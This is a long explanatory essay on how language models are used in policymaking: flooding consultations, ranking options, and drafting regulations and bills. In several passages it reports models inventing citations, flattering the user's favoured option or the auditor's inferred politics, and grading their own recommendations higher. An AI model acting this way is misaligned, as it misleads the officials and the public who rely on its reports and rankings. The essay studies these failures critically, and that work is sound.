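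Even early language models could be used to flood a public consultation with fake comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. He submitted them through the official website, where they made up more than half of all the comments received, and then told the agency. People he asked to tell the machine's comments from real ones did no better than chance. Fake comments can also be produced in bulk without a language model. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on American internet rules in 2017 were fake.

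A flood of machine-written replies can make a view look less common than it is, as well as more common. If 500 of 5,000 genuine replies raise an objection, its share is 10%. Adding 20,000 machine-written replies on other subjects reduces that share to 2%. The Incubator for AI left out themes below 5% when it checked Consult's rankings on the benefits consultation, so a similar check would then exclude the objection.

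Departments have several possible defences:

- They can group similar replies and report campaigns separately. This costs little, but it works badly on letters that a model has deliberately varied.
- They can make people prove who they are. This limits invented respondents, but it puts off people who fear their employer or don't want the government to have their address, and a campaign can still borrow the names of real supporters.
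- They can try to detect machine-written text. Detectors make mistakes, and a reply that a model wrote may still express a real person's opinion. Someone who struggles with written English has a good reason to use one.
- They can survey a random sample of residents to find out how common a view is. A flood can't easily get into the sample, but a survey takes money and weeks, and it won't turn up the bus companies' timetables.

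If officials judge arguments on their merits, people have much less reason to flood a consultation, because repeating an argument adds nothing. But someone could still use a model to invent a thousand different technical objections, and officials would have to investigate each one. For the pedestrian project, it is probably sensible to combine a small survey for opinions with an open consultation for arguments, and to check identities only if the consultation is flooded.

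### References to sources that do not exist

Officials also use models to summarise research, and a model may cite studies that don't exist. On 10 April 2026, South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. Its reference list contained several fictitious sources, which a language model had apparently invented. Khusela Diko, who chairs parliament's committee on communications, called for the draft's withdrawal on 25 April, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it the next day. He confirmed that the sources were fictitious and said the problem was more than a technical issue because it had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility.

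The department suspended four officials, including a chief director, during an internal investigation. Two outside law firms took on the disciplinary process and a review of policy documents. Before publication, the draft had passed an official impact assessment, senior officials across government had agreed to it, and Cabinet had approved it, apparently without anyone looking up the references.

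A similar failure occurred in Australia in 2025, when the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of its welfare compliance system that the consultancy Deloitte had written under a contract worth about A$440,000. The review cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. After the academic Christopher Rudge pointed out the errors, Deloitte disclosed its use of GPT-4o in a corrected version and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the review's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

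The White House gave a similar defence in May 2025, after the news site NOTUS reported that seven studies cited in a government report on children's health did not exist. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and said they didn't undermine the report's substance. The administration published a corrected version. Leavitt said she couldn't say whether anyone had used AI, and no official publicly took responsibility as Malatsi had.

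It is hard to accept that the substance is unaffected. Either the recommendations relied on the missing studies and lost that support when the studies turned out not to exist, or somebody had added the studies to make a settled conclusion look researched. Software can quickly check whether a source exists or whether a quotation appears word for word in a consultation reply, but it is harder to tell whether a real study supports the claim attached to it. On the pedestrian project, the official who cites a study of speed limits should open it and find the supporting passage herself, which might take ten minutes per source.

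## Proposing and ranking options

Once the department has analysed its collision data and read the consultation replies, someone has to use them to draw up a short list of measures for the minister and say which looks best. She can choose anything on the list or send it back, but whoever writes it has a good deal of control over what she chooses. Two researchers worked out the extent of this control in the 1970s.

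### How a list steers a free choice

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses local votes on public spending, such as votes on school budgets in Oregon. A school board proposes a budget, and residents can only approve it or accept an amount set by law. Romer and Rosenthal call the board the agenda setter and assume it wants the largest budget it can get, perhaps because the people who run the schools sincerely believe in them.

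The minister can stand in for the voters. Her department spends £10m a year on pedestrian safety, and she would ideally spend £30m. Suppose she minds spending too much exactly as much as spending too little. The road-safety team, which wants all the money it can get, sends her a single proposal, and the only alternative is no change. No change leaves her £20m below her ideal, so she will accept anything less than £20m above it, which means anything under £50m. The team asks for £49m and gets it. If current spending is $q$ and her ideal is a higher figure $m$, the ceiling is

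$$x_{\max} = 2m - q$$

The minister has chosen the better of her two options and nobody has deceived her, but she is still spending £19m more than she wanted to.

The ceiling rises as the status quo gets worse. If the department spent nothing now, the team could get her to approve almost £60m, but if it already spent £20m, the ceiling would be £40m. Oddly, Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off when the board may raise some tax without asking them, because a "no" vote then does them less harm. A minister who has publicly promised to prevent a hundred deaths a year is in a similarly weak position, because doing nothing would break her promise.

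The £50m figure depends on the minister disliking overspending and underspending equally, which Romer and Rosenthal don't require. They do assume that the setter knows what the voters want. The minister could avoid this outcome by asking for a £30m version, because the team's power comes from the lack of competing proposals. But a longer list doesn't necessarily help. If the team offered £10m, £45m and £60m, she would take £45m and might think she had been moderate.

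With budgets she can at least see that £30m is missing, because amounts of money have a natural order. Measures have no such order, so she couldn't tell from a list of lower speed limits, new crossings and more cameras that another option was missing. Moving forty bus stops so that passengers needn't cross a main road, for example, might have been cheaper than any of them.

### When a model writes the list

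Unlike the school board in the 1978 article, a language model may have no aim of its own on road safety, and it won't press for £49m unless someone's prompt steers it that way. Its lists can still lean the same way every time because of its training, the way the official worded the question or, because the model is sycophantic, the measure she seems to favour.

This makes the problem milder in one respect, since nobody is pushing the minister to the limit of what she will accept, but harder to deal with in others. She knows that the road-safety team favours spending on road safety and can discount its advice accordingly. She doesn't know which options a model favours until someone has tested it. An official who dropped raised crossings from the list can say why, whereas a model may never have generated them, so there is no decision to ask about. If thirty departments use the same model, they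 may all overlook the same measure, while thirty officials would probably have overlooked different ones.

### Whoever sets the weights has decided

Suppose two measures remain on the list, and a civil servant scores each out of ten on three criteria. He multiplies each score by a weight, based on how much the criterion matters, and adds up the results for each measure.

| | Lives saved | Low cost | Public acceptance | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
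|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limits | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| New crossings | 6 | 4 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

Switching from the first set of weights to the second turns a comfortable win for lower limits into a comfortable loss, even though the scores stay the same. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides between the two measures, and more research on pedestrians won't show which weights are right. If cost keeps its weight of 0.2, the ranking reverses when public acceptance has a weight of about 0.36.

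The scores involve judgements too. The civil servant might have scored the acceptance expected a year after the change, once drivers were used to it, and given lower limits a 6 instead of a 3. Lower limits would then win under the second set of weights as well, by 7.3 to 7.1.

An official who asks a model "Which of these is best?" gets a ranking without the weights behind it. The ranking still reflects some trade-off between lives, money and popularity, which a researcher can estimate from the model's answers. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) gave GPT-4o mini short scenarios in which a minister or central banker had to rate one of five economic policies from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied seven predicted outcomes, each with a higher and a lower value, and the model produced 64,000 ratings. In a regression, high unemployment lowered the rating by 16 points, inequality and environmental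 harm by 14 each, the risk of a banking crisis by 13, public debt by 9 and inflation by 7. High growth raised it by only 3. Four other models, tested on one of the policies, also reacted most to unemployment and least to growth and inflation.

Chupilkin calls this a left-of-centre orientation, which seems a little hasty, because each effect depends on the size of the difference in the scenario. High growth meant two percentage points above the forecast instead of half a point, and a gap of five points might well have had a larger effect than unemployment did. The models are also about two years old. But the experiment shows that a model can apply fairly stable weights that nobody gave it and that an official reading its ranking won't see.

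Models' scores have some other quirks that matter for ranking:

- They bunch together. Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, compared GPT models with economists at the International Monetary Fund. The models' ratings were 71% to 75% accurate, but they were higher than the economists' and less spread out. If every measure gets a 7 or an 8, a chance difference between two runs can settle the order.
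- They can favour the model's own work. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), two of the three models used as graders gave higher scores to recommendations they had written themselves. A model that ranks a mixed list may therefore mark down the officials' ideas.
- They depend on wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) put one voting dilemma to 82 models in two logically equivalent versions. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. This wasn't a policy question, but "lower limits would save 32 people" and "128 people would still die" are equivalent in much the same way.

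Few studies have tested models' rankings against official ones. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had models rank households for homelessness services and found that their rankings had almost no correlation, or even a negative one, with the official scoring systems. The models were ranking people, not policies, and the official systems may have faults. Still, the result suggests that a model may not reproduce a department's priorities if it hasn't been told them.

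### How good the proposals are

Early results were discouraging. Safaei and Longo (*The End of the Policy Analyst?*, 2024) asked retired senior officials to judge briefing notes written by machines, by people, and by machines with human editing. The machines' notes weren't useful on their own but might supplement an analyst's work, according to a summary in The Living Library, a digest of research on governance. At the Bank of Italy, Biancotti and Camassa (*Loquacity and Visible Emotion*, 2024) tested ChatGPT as a policy adviser and judged outlines to be among its most useful outputs.

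Those tests are now mainly of historical interest. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared proposals for reforming Chinese social security and found DeepSeek-R1's more innovative than those of human researchers. The model's plans involved several ministries, numerical targets and phased timetables. By the study's own account, its method can't quantify the difference. The result also calls for caution because a model can write a phased timetable with targets in seconds, whether or not any ministry could keep to it.

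A British trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, gives more direct evidence of what a list leaves out. According to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025), the team wrote one evidence review with AI and another without. The two reviews shared four references. Another 18 appeared only in the AI-assisted review and 16 only in the human one, and the team considered both sets credible. Each review reached three conclusions, two of which were similar. The government departments involved thought the human first draft was stronger, and it needed less revision. But each process missed most of the sources the other found, which is a reason to use both.

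None of these tests measured whether a list of options had gaps, and the standard benchmarks may even reward them. In *POLIS-Bench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked models for solutions to problems drawn from existing policy documents, then had another model mark each solution against a reference answer. One criterion was whether the solution contained information that the reference lacked. Bao and colleagues also marked open-ended answers by how closely they matched a reference. A model could therefore lose marks for including a good idea that the original policy left out.

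### Why models' lists look alike

Research on whether models' ideas resemble one another has mostly studied products and metaphors, not public policy. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that models' product ideas could be exceptionally strong individually but were less varied than people's. The models mostly proposed commercially plausible products, while people also tried stranger ones that buyers often didn't want. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a single list of ten ideas will look inventive, but lists from a hundred fresh sessions keep returning to the same few ideas. An official who sees only one list can't detect this repetition.

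Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and compared the lists, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers warn that asking several models may therefore add less variety than one would hope.

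Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores had no proper baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a vocabulary, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains, but Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish it. They also point out that nobody had measured how similar people's answers were.

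*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for 23 open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 13 languages. Two answers to the same question had an average similarity score of 0.657 if they came from two people, 0.750 if from two models, and 0.857 if from one model asked twice. Asking a second model instead of the same one again therefore closes about half the gap between one model and a group of people.

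Models' ideas are probably more alike than those of unrelated people. But the people in that comparison were volunteers from around the world, while the department's list would otherwise come from three officials who work near each other, went to similar universities and remember the same dispute over speed cameras. Nobody seems to have measured how varied such a group's ideas are, and the model's might be more varied.

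### Political slant

A model's list of policy options can also lean politically. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a standard political questionnaire and scored their answers from −2 (left) to 2 (right). The models' averages lay between −1.23 and −0.42. They moved to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican, and rightward shifts were about eight times as large as leftward ones. Earlier studies summarised in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) also place most leading models left of centre, though the evidence on xAI's Grok is mixed.

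Answers to questionnaires may reveal little about how a model would rank actual measures. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, cites work showing that models' abstract positions don't predict how they would vote in particular referendums. His own experiment used concrete decisions: in September and October 2026, he asked five chatbot set-ups, three of them versions of Claude, to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to 5. All five gave Obama's and Biden's actions a positive average score and those of both Trump administrations a negative one. Two different set-ups asked about the same action on the same day disagreed on whether its effect was good or bad only 4.3% of the time.

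Vasilyev is right that this is evidence that the judgements are robust, but they could still all be biased in the same direction, and there is no agreed answer to compare them with. The experiment also included 15 hypothetical reforms, which he selected with guidance from Claude Opus 5 because they were meant to be beneficial. The chatbots rated those reforms from 1 to 5, so they could not rate any of them as harmful on balance. Any department that uses models to draft options and then to score them should allow negative scores.

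For the pedestrian project, a general left–right slant may not matter much when the choice is between crossings and speed limits. It is more likely to affect whether a model suggests paying for them through fines, taxes or charges on property developers.

### Whether slanted advice changes people's choices

Slant matters more if it sways officials and ministers, and two experiments suggest that it often sways people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant only suggested how sentences might continue. People who had it wrote more in line with its view, and their answers to a survey afterwards shifted in the same direction.

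*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) studied tasks closer to a minister's job. The researchers asked 299 Americans, split about equally between Democrats and Republicans, to form opinions on obscure political topics and to act as a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants discussed their choices with a neutral model or one instructed to be liberal or conservative. Those who talked to a slanted model tended to move towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own politics. The effect was only slightly weaker among people who knew more about AI.

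In both experiments, the researchers had made the models far more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't do this, and they found that chats mostly pulled people away from their initial leanings. The participants in the two experiments were also often new to the subject. An official who has worked on road safety for ten years should be harder to sway than they were, but a new transport minister is probably more like the participants.

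### The case for asking a model

Officials who draw up options by hand also miss some, because with three days until the submission is due, most people write down the measures they already know. A model can produce fifty options in a minute, including some from countries whose reports nobody in the department can read, and it can give the best argument against each one. Even if thirty of them are useless, an experienced official can cross those out in a morning.

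Using models to find options helps most where there are few officials. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue describes how Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives who has no paid staff, used models to compare how other states protect the personal data they hold. The comparison drew her attention to a Californian law. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about that law and decided to introduce a bill based on it.

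Ryan Calo, a law professor, worries in the same article that models trained on existing laws will make new laws conform to the old ones. That objection is fair when a government wants to try something new. But Vermont didn't need a new kind of law, and a small town with a dangerous junction doesn't need a new kind of crossing, so borrowing something ordinary that works elsewhere would be an improvement.

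Officials can also use a model to challenge a view they already hold. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT, and some worried about what he might be typing into it. His spokesman said he didn't share sensitive information.

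By his own account, Kristersson's use looks advisory. He starts with a view and asks for reasons to doubt it, so the model adds to his options instead of limiting them. Outsiders have only his word for this. The habit would also become less useful if the officials who brief him used the same models, because the second opinion would then repeat the first, and the agreement might wrongly reassure him.

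A model can also work from people's own views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested a system called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. In small groups, each person wrote down an opinion on a political question. One model drafted several statements that the whole group might endorse, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select a winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The mediators were other participants, and professionals might have done better.

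The members themselves supplied the opinions and judged the result, which is an advantage over asking a model what it thinks. The researchers still made some important choices, including the voting rule and the decision to look for common ground. For the pedestrian project, such a system could help motorists, parents and bus companies find a proposal they can all accept. Their agreement wouldn't show whether the proposal would save lives, because people can agree on a measure that doesn't work.

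### Four safeguards

*Officials write their own list first.* *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity* reports that early ideas constrain later ones, in people as well as in models, so an official who reads the model's list first will probably produce variations on it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of people writing metaphors, the best results came when people had the ideas and a model polished the wording. The official should spend half an hour on her own list, ask the model for another in a fresh session without showing it hers, and then combine the two. This takes little time and is probably the most useful of the four, provided she knows enough about roads to write a list of her own.

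*Several models draw up lists.* How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three models each have a 50% chance of omitting raised crossings, independently of one another, all three will omit them only 12.5% of the time ($0.5^3$). If the models all omit them for the same reason, such as how rarely raised crossings appear in their training data, the figure stays at 50%. The similarity scores suggest that the actual figure is somewhere in between.

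Changing the question may vary the answers more than changing the model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more varied. The official could tell the model that the minister has ruled out lower speed limits, or ask only for measures that cost less than £1m. Asking it to answer as a bus driver or a blind pedestrian probably won't help much, because the metaphor study found that models playing people of different backgrounds didn't reproduce the variety of real people's answers. The department can ring a bus company to get drivers' views instead.

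*The minister sets the weights.* She has to do this before anyone sees the totals, as with the specification for the data analysis. Few ministers have an exact weight for public acceptance in mind, but she doesn't need one. The civil servant can tell her that crossings rank first if acceptance counts for more than about a third of the total, and ask whether she would give it more or less than that. She should also see the list of criteria, because if the model chose them and left out access for disabled people, that criterion has a weight of zero however she adjusts the other three.

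*The submission shows the rejected options.* In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter's power disappears if the £30m version is in an annex and the minister is free to pick it. An annex can't list measures that nobody thought of, so it works best alongside the first two safeguards. The annex matters more when a model is involved, because long lists are now so easy to produce. If officials and models come up with sixty measures, somebody has to cut them to three. If a model does the cutting, it sets the agenda, even if people wrote all sixty.

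The annex needs only one line for each measure, giving the reason of the official who rejected it. "Raised crossings: too slow to build" would be enough, because the minister can dispute it. She has five years, and she may know of a council that built a dozen raised crossings in two years.

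## Writing the text of rules and bills

Suppose the minister reads the submission and chooses lower speeds near schools. The police can't enforce that phrase, so a legislative lawyer has to turn it into a regulation. Policy officials normally send her written instructions, she replies with questions about what they want, and after a few rounds they have a text. A model can draft the regulation from the words "lower speeds near schools" in a few seconds, without the officials first clarifying what they want.

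### What a drafter has to decide

The model might return something like this (the clause is invented):

> 1. A council must set a speed limit of 20 mph on every road, other than a main road, within 300 metres of a school entrance.
> 2. The limit applies on school days between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m.
> 3. A council may exempt a road if the limit would cause unreasonable delay to bus services.
> 4. The limit does not apply to an emergency vehicle answering a call.
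> 5. A driver who exceeds the limit is liable to a fine of up to £200.
> 6. "School" means a place that provides full-time education for children aged 5 to 16.

The minister chose only the general idea, and nearly every phrase in the clause settles a question she may never have considered. Because the clause looks finished, an official in a hurry could easily approve it.

| Wording in the clause | Another possible wording | What would change |
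|---|---|---|
| "must set" | "may set" | Each council could decide for itself |
| "20 mph" | "25 mph" | Journeys would be quicker and collisions more severe |
| "other than a main road" | (no exception) | The limit would cover the busiest roads |
| "300 metres" | "500 metres" | The area covered would nearly triple |
| "school days between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m." | "at all times" | Evening clubs and weekend matches would count |
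| "unreasonable delay" | "a delay of more than two minutes" | Councils would have less room to grant exemptions |
| "an emergency vehicle answering a call" | "an emergency vehicle" | Ambulances could also speed back to base |
| "up to £200" | "the usual speeding penalty" | Speeding near a school might cost more or less than elsewhere |
| "aged 5 to 16" | "under 18" | Nurseries and sixth-form colleges might count |

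"Must" creates a duty, as "shall" does in many American laws, while "may" gives discretion. If the rule says "must", the minister overrules every council in the country. She can leave the decision to them by using "may", but if the councils responsible for half the affected streets do nothing, she could lose about half the benefit, a risk she would probably want to know about before signing.

The distance looks like a technical detail, but it can change what kind of policy this is. In a town with a school every $d$ kilometres in each direction, circles of radius $r$ around the schools cover this share of the town, as long as they don't overlap:

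$$\frac{\pi r^2}{d^2}$$

If the schools are one kilometre apart, a radius of 300 metres covers 28% of the town and a radius of 500 metres covers 79%. A drafter can therefore turn a speed limit around schools into one that covers most of the town just by changing the radius.

Definitions are easy to overlook because they are dull. A drafter working on a traffic rule may copy the definition of "school" from an education law, which used it to decide which schools to inspect, and so leave out nurseries, whose pupils are least able to judge traffic. An American bill that gives money to "states" has to specify whether the District of Columbia and tribal nations get any. A clause can also omit necessary details. The traffic rule in this example has no start date and doesn't require anyone to pay for the signs.

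The text also has to fit existing law. If an older regulation sets 30 mph on the same streets, the new one must amend it, or drivers will face two limits. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher points out that a lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court case, but would find it much harder to check that the rule is consistent with all the relevant cases.

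American agencies also have to write a preamble, often far longer than the rule itself, that explains why the agency is acting, answers the significant comments and defends the agency's choices. The US Department of Transportation tightened its requirements in April 2026, according to The National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement, Rulemaking*. Each rulemaking now needs either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why one isn't warranted. If the costs exceed the benefits, the department has to explain why it wants the rule anyway.

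### The Transportation Department's plan

Three months before that, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, had reported that the same department planned to write its rules with Google's Gemini. The report relied on departmental records and interviews with six employees. More than 100 staff had attended a demonstration in December 2025. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. "We want good enough," he said, according to the meeting notes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

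At the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that puts a rule out for comment. One employee remembered that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the rule people would have to obey.

This makes the figure of 80% to 90% hard to interpret. If 90 pages of a 100-page document are preamble, a model could write 90% of it and leave every binding word to the staff. A preamble is supposed to contain the agency's actual reasons, so that division of labour would be reasonable only if preambles were the "word salad" that the presenter reportedly called them. A model can write plausible reasons for either a 300-metre zone or a 500-metre one, so if nobody in the agency had a reason for choosing between them, readers of the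 preamble won't be able to tell.

Some of the department's staff were alarmed, and its former acting chief AI officer, Mike Horton, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted that the department was as far ahead as it claimed, and one called it marketing. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Donald Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. These losses give it an obvious reason to want a fast drafter, but also leave fewer people who would notice a missing exception.

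Public accounts since January mostly describe more modest uses. The deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said in July 2026 that AI was making rulemaking "faster, more effective". His example, in Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026), was digesting tens of thousands of public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, describes software that sorts comments submitted to the department by subject and sentiment.

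An internal Department of Transportation (2026) policy dated 26 August encourages staff to use AI wherever appropriate. If they use it for a "final DOT action document", a qualified employee must review and validate the results. The main text of the policy has no separate requirements for drafting regulations, so it neither confirms the January plan nor rules it out. ProPublica had reported, citing one employee, that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration that was unpublished at the time. Outsiders can't check what Gemini contributed without knowing which rule it was.

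MeriTalk's *DOT's Chaudhry Says Trust Is Key to Scaling AI Across Government* reports a test that Anil Chaudhry, one of the department's AI advisers, described for deciding when to use a model more widely. Reviewers compare work by people and by a model without knowing which is which, and once they can't tell the difference, the department can expand the model's use. Chaudhry was talking about office work generally. The test would be a poor one for regulations, because an error such as a wrong radius doesn't change how well a clause reads.

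### A test with an airline refund rule

A researcher can learn more by giving a model the documents from a finished rulemaking and comparing its draft with the real rule. Raso (2025) did this in *AI-Generated Regulation*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a Transportation Department proposal to make airlines refund baggage fees when bags arrive late. He also gave it the substantive comments on the proposal and asked for a final rule.

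The department had received about 29 comments, including 14 from airlines and four from consumer groups. Raso then repeated the exercise with only four comments, two from airline associations and two from travellers' groups.

| | Department's proposal | Department's final rule | Claude, all comments | Claude, four comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due on domestic flights after | 12 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
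| Refund due on international flights after | 25 hours | 15 or 30 hours, depending on the flight's length | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Clock starts when | The passenger can leave the plane | The passenger can leave the plane | The passenger reports the bag missing | The passenger can leave the plane |
| Can the clock stop while the bag waits at the airport? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a passenger lands at noon after a domestic flight, reports her bag missing at one o'clock and gets it back at half past six the next morning. The real rule entitles her to a refund because the bag came 18½ hours after she landed. In the draft that Claude wrote from all the comments, the delay is counted from when she reported the bag missing, so it is only 17½ hours and she gets no refund.

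That draft also contradicts itself. In the text Raso printed, the definition of a significantly delayed bag counts the 18 hours from the flight's arrival, but a later section counts them from the passenger's report. A passenger can therefore be entitled to a refund under one section but not the other. The preamble describes a fine of $100 a day for each late refund, but the printed text breaks off mid-sentence before the section on penalties.

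Raso judged the drafts himself, mainly by comparing them with the department's rule. He thought the draft based on all the comments was far too cursory and neglected some key issues, so it wouldn't have saved staff much time. Claude's summaries of the comments were better and generally captured the main points. He was more troubled by the draft's policy changes, all of which favoured the airlines. The draft based on four comments was closer to the department's rule. He suggests that a model may give too much weight to the number of comments supporting a position and too little to the strength of their arguments.

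The model probably set longer deadlines because, when 14 airlines ask for more time, that request takes up much of the text it works from. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of comments, because cutting them to four also removed some arguments. For example, the longer deadlines in the first draft came with an explanation about the difficulties of very cheap airlines. A cleaner test would be to paste in the same airline's letter ten times and see whether the deadline changed.

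Raso published one draft for each set of comments, all on one rule. The model is more than two years old, and current ones can write much longer documents, so the brevity and the broken-off ending probably don't reflect what models can do now. The department's rule is also an imperfect standard for comparison, since another administration might reasonably have sided with the airlines.

Claude easily justified both results. In one draft it described its deadlines as the longest the law allowed, which took account of the airlines' difficulties. In the other it described much shorter deadlines as the law's minimum standards and an appropriate balance between passengers and airlines. The law allowed a range of deadlines, and the selection of comments apparently determined which end of the range Claude chose. An official who saw only one of these drafts would have found its reasoning acceptable.

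### Machine-drafted bills in Congress

Members of the US House of Representatives take their ideas to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn them into bills. In August 2026, several news outlets reported that bills written by ChatGPT and Claude were overwhelming the office and took longer to fix than to write from scratch. All these reports are based on a Politico article by Owen Dahlkamp, published on 17 August, which drew on interviews with eight current and former officials.

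*AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to only one anonymous person, who had advised the office on AI. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* later attributed it to Politico's "sources", in the plural. The person may well be right, but the reports don't include timings or a count of AI-drafted bills.

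There is better evidence that the office is busy. According to figures its head, Warren Burke, gave Congress in March, it prepared 30,494 bills in 2023 and 2024, almost three for every bill that members introduced. Requests in 2025 were 72% higher than two years earlier, Gizmodo reports. The office has hired many more lawyers, but the average experience of its lawyers has fallen by 22% since the 2019–20 Congress, and 58% now have less than ten years' service. AI could have caused some of the increase in requests by making first drafts easy to write, but these figures don't show how much.

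A bad draft may also take longer to repair than to replace. Politico's interviewees described wrong terms and incorrect or invented citations of laws, and a lawyer has to check every one. She also has to work out which wording was deliberate. If a member's aide brings her a finished bill that lowers speed limits near schools but leaves out nurseries, she has to find out whether he meant to exclude them, and he may not know. If he had only asked for lower limits near schools, she could have asked whether to include nurseries before drafting the bill. According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the Politico article, people who bring in machine-written drafts often can't explain clearly what they want the law to achieve.

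Some uses in Congress are less ambitious. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Republican aide who uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Such an amendment may change little more than a sum of money, which leaves few choices to the model. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that a group of conservative House Republicans produced a budget plan in January 2026 with the help of a tool they called the Byrd Bot. They had built it to generate text that complied with a Senate rule requiring each provision in certain bills to affect the budget. A lawyer can check each provision against that rule, but the bot could still alter a policy while making it comply.

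Babel reports no confirmed case of the House or Senate voting on a bill that a model wrote entirely, but a city council in Brazil has voted on one. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The 36-member council passed it unanimously, and Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it only after it took effect. He said his colleagues might have rejected it if they had known. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent.

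The councillors had been misled about where the text came from, but they could all read it. The ordinance was short and its purpose, banning one charge, was clear, so they probably kept effective authority over the main decision. They may have paid less attention to smaller questions, such as how a resident proves that someone stole the meter. The case is weak evidence that a council could control a model's draft of a long, technical law, because a hundred pages of definitions are harder to understand.

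### Narrower uses

Several governments use models for work related to the legal text but have people write the text itself. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws. A model wrote first drafts of explanatory notes, which tell readers in plain language what each clause of a bill does. The lawyer who wrote a clause can tell at once whether the note is right. A wrong note may also be useful, since people may misread the same clause that the model misread. The office was still worried about over-reliance. This concern has some basis, because a member of parliament may read only the note.

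In Italy, the Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, find overlaps and flag amendments that may be meant only to obstruct a bill. The Chamber of Deputies is backing a project that summarises amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Grouping saves a lot of reading when members table thousands of amendments, but it carries the same risk as merging themes in a consultation. Two amendments to the school clause might be identical except that one uses "must" and the other "may". Software that compares wording would rate them as almost identical, though they would have quite different effects.

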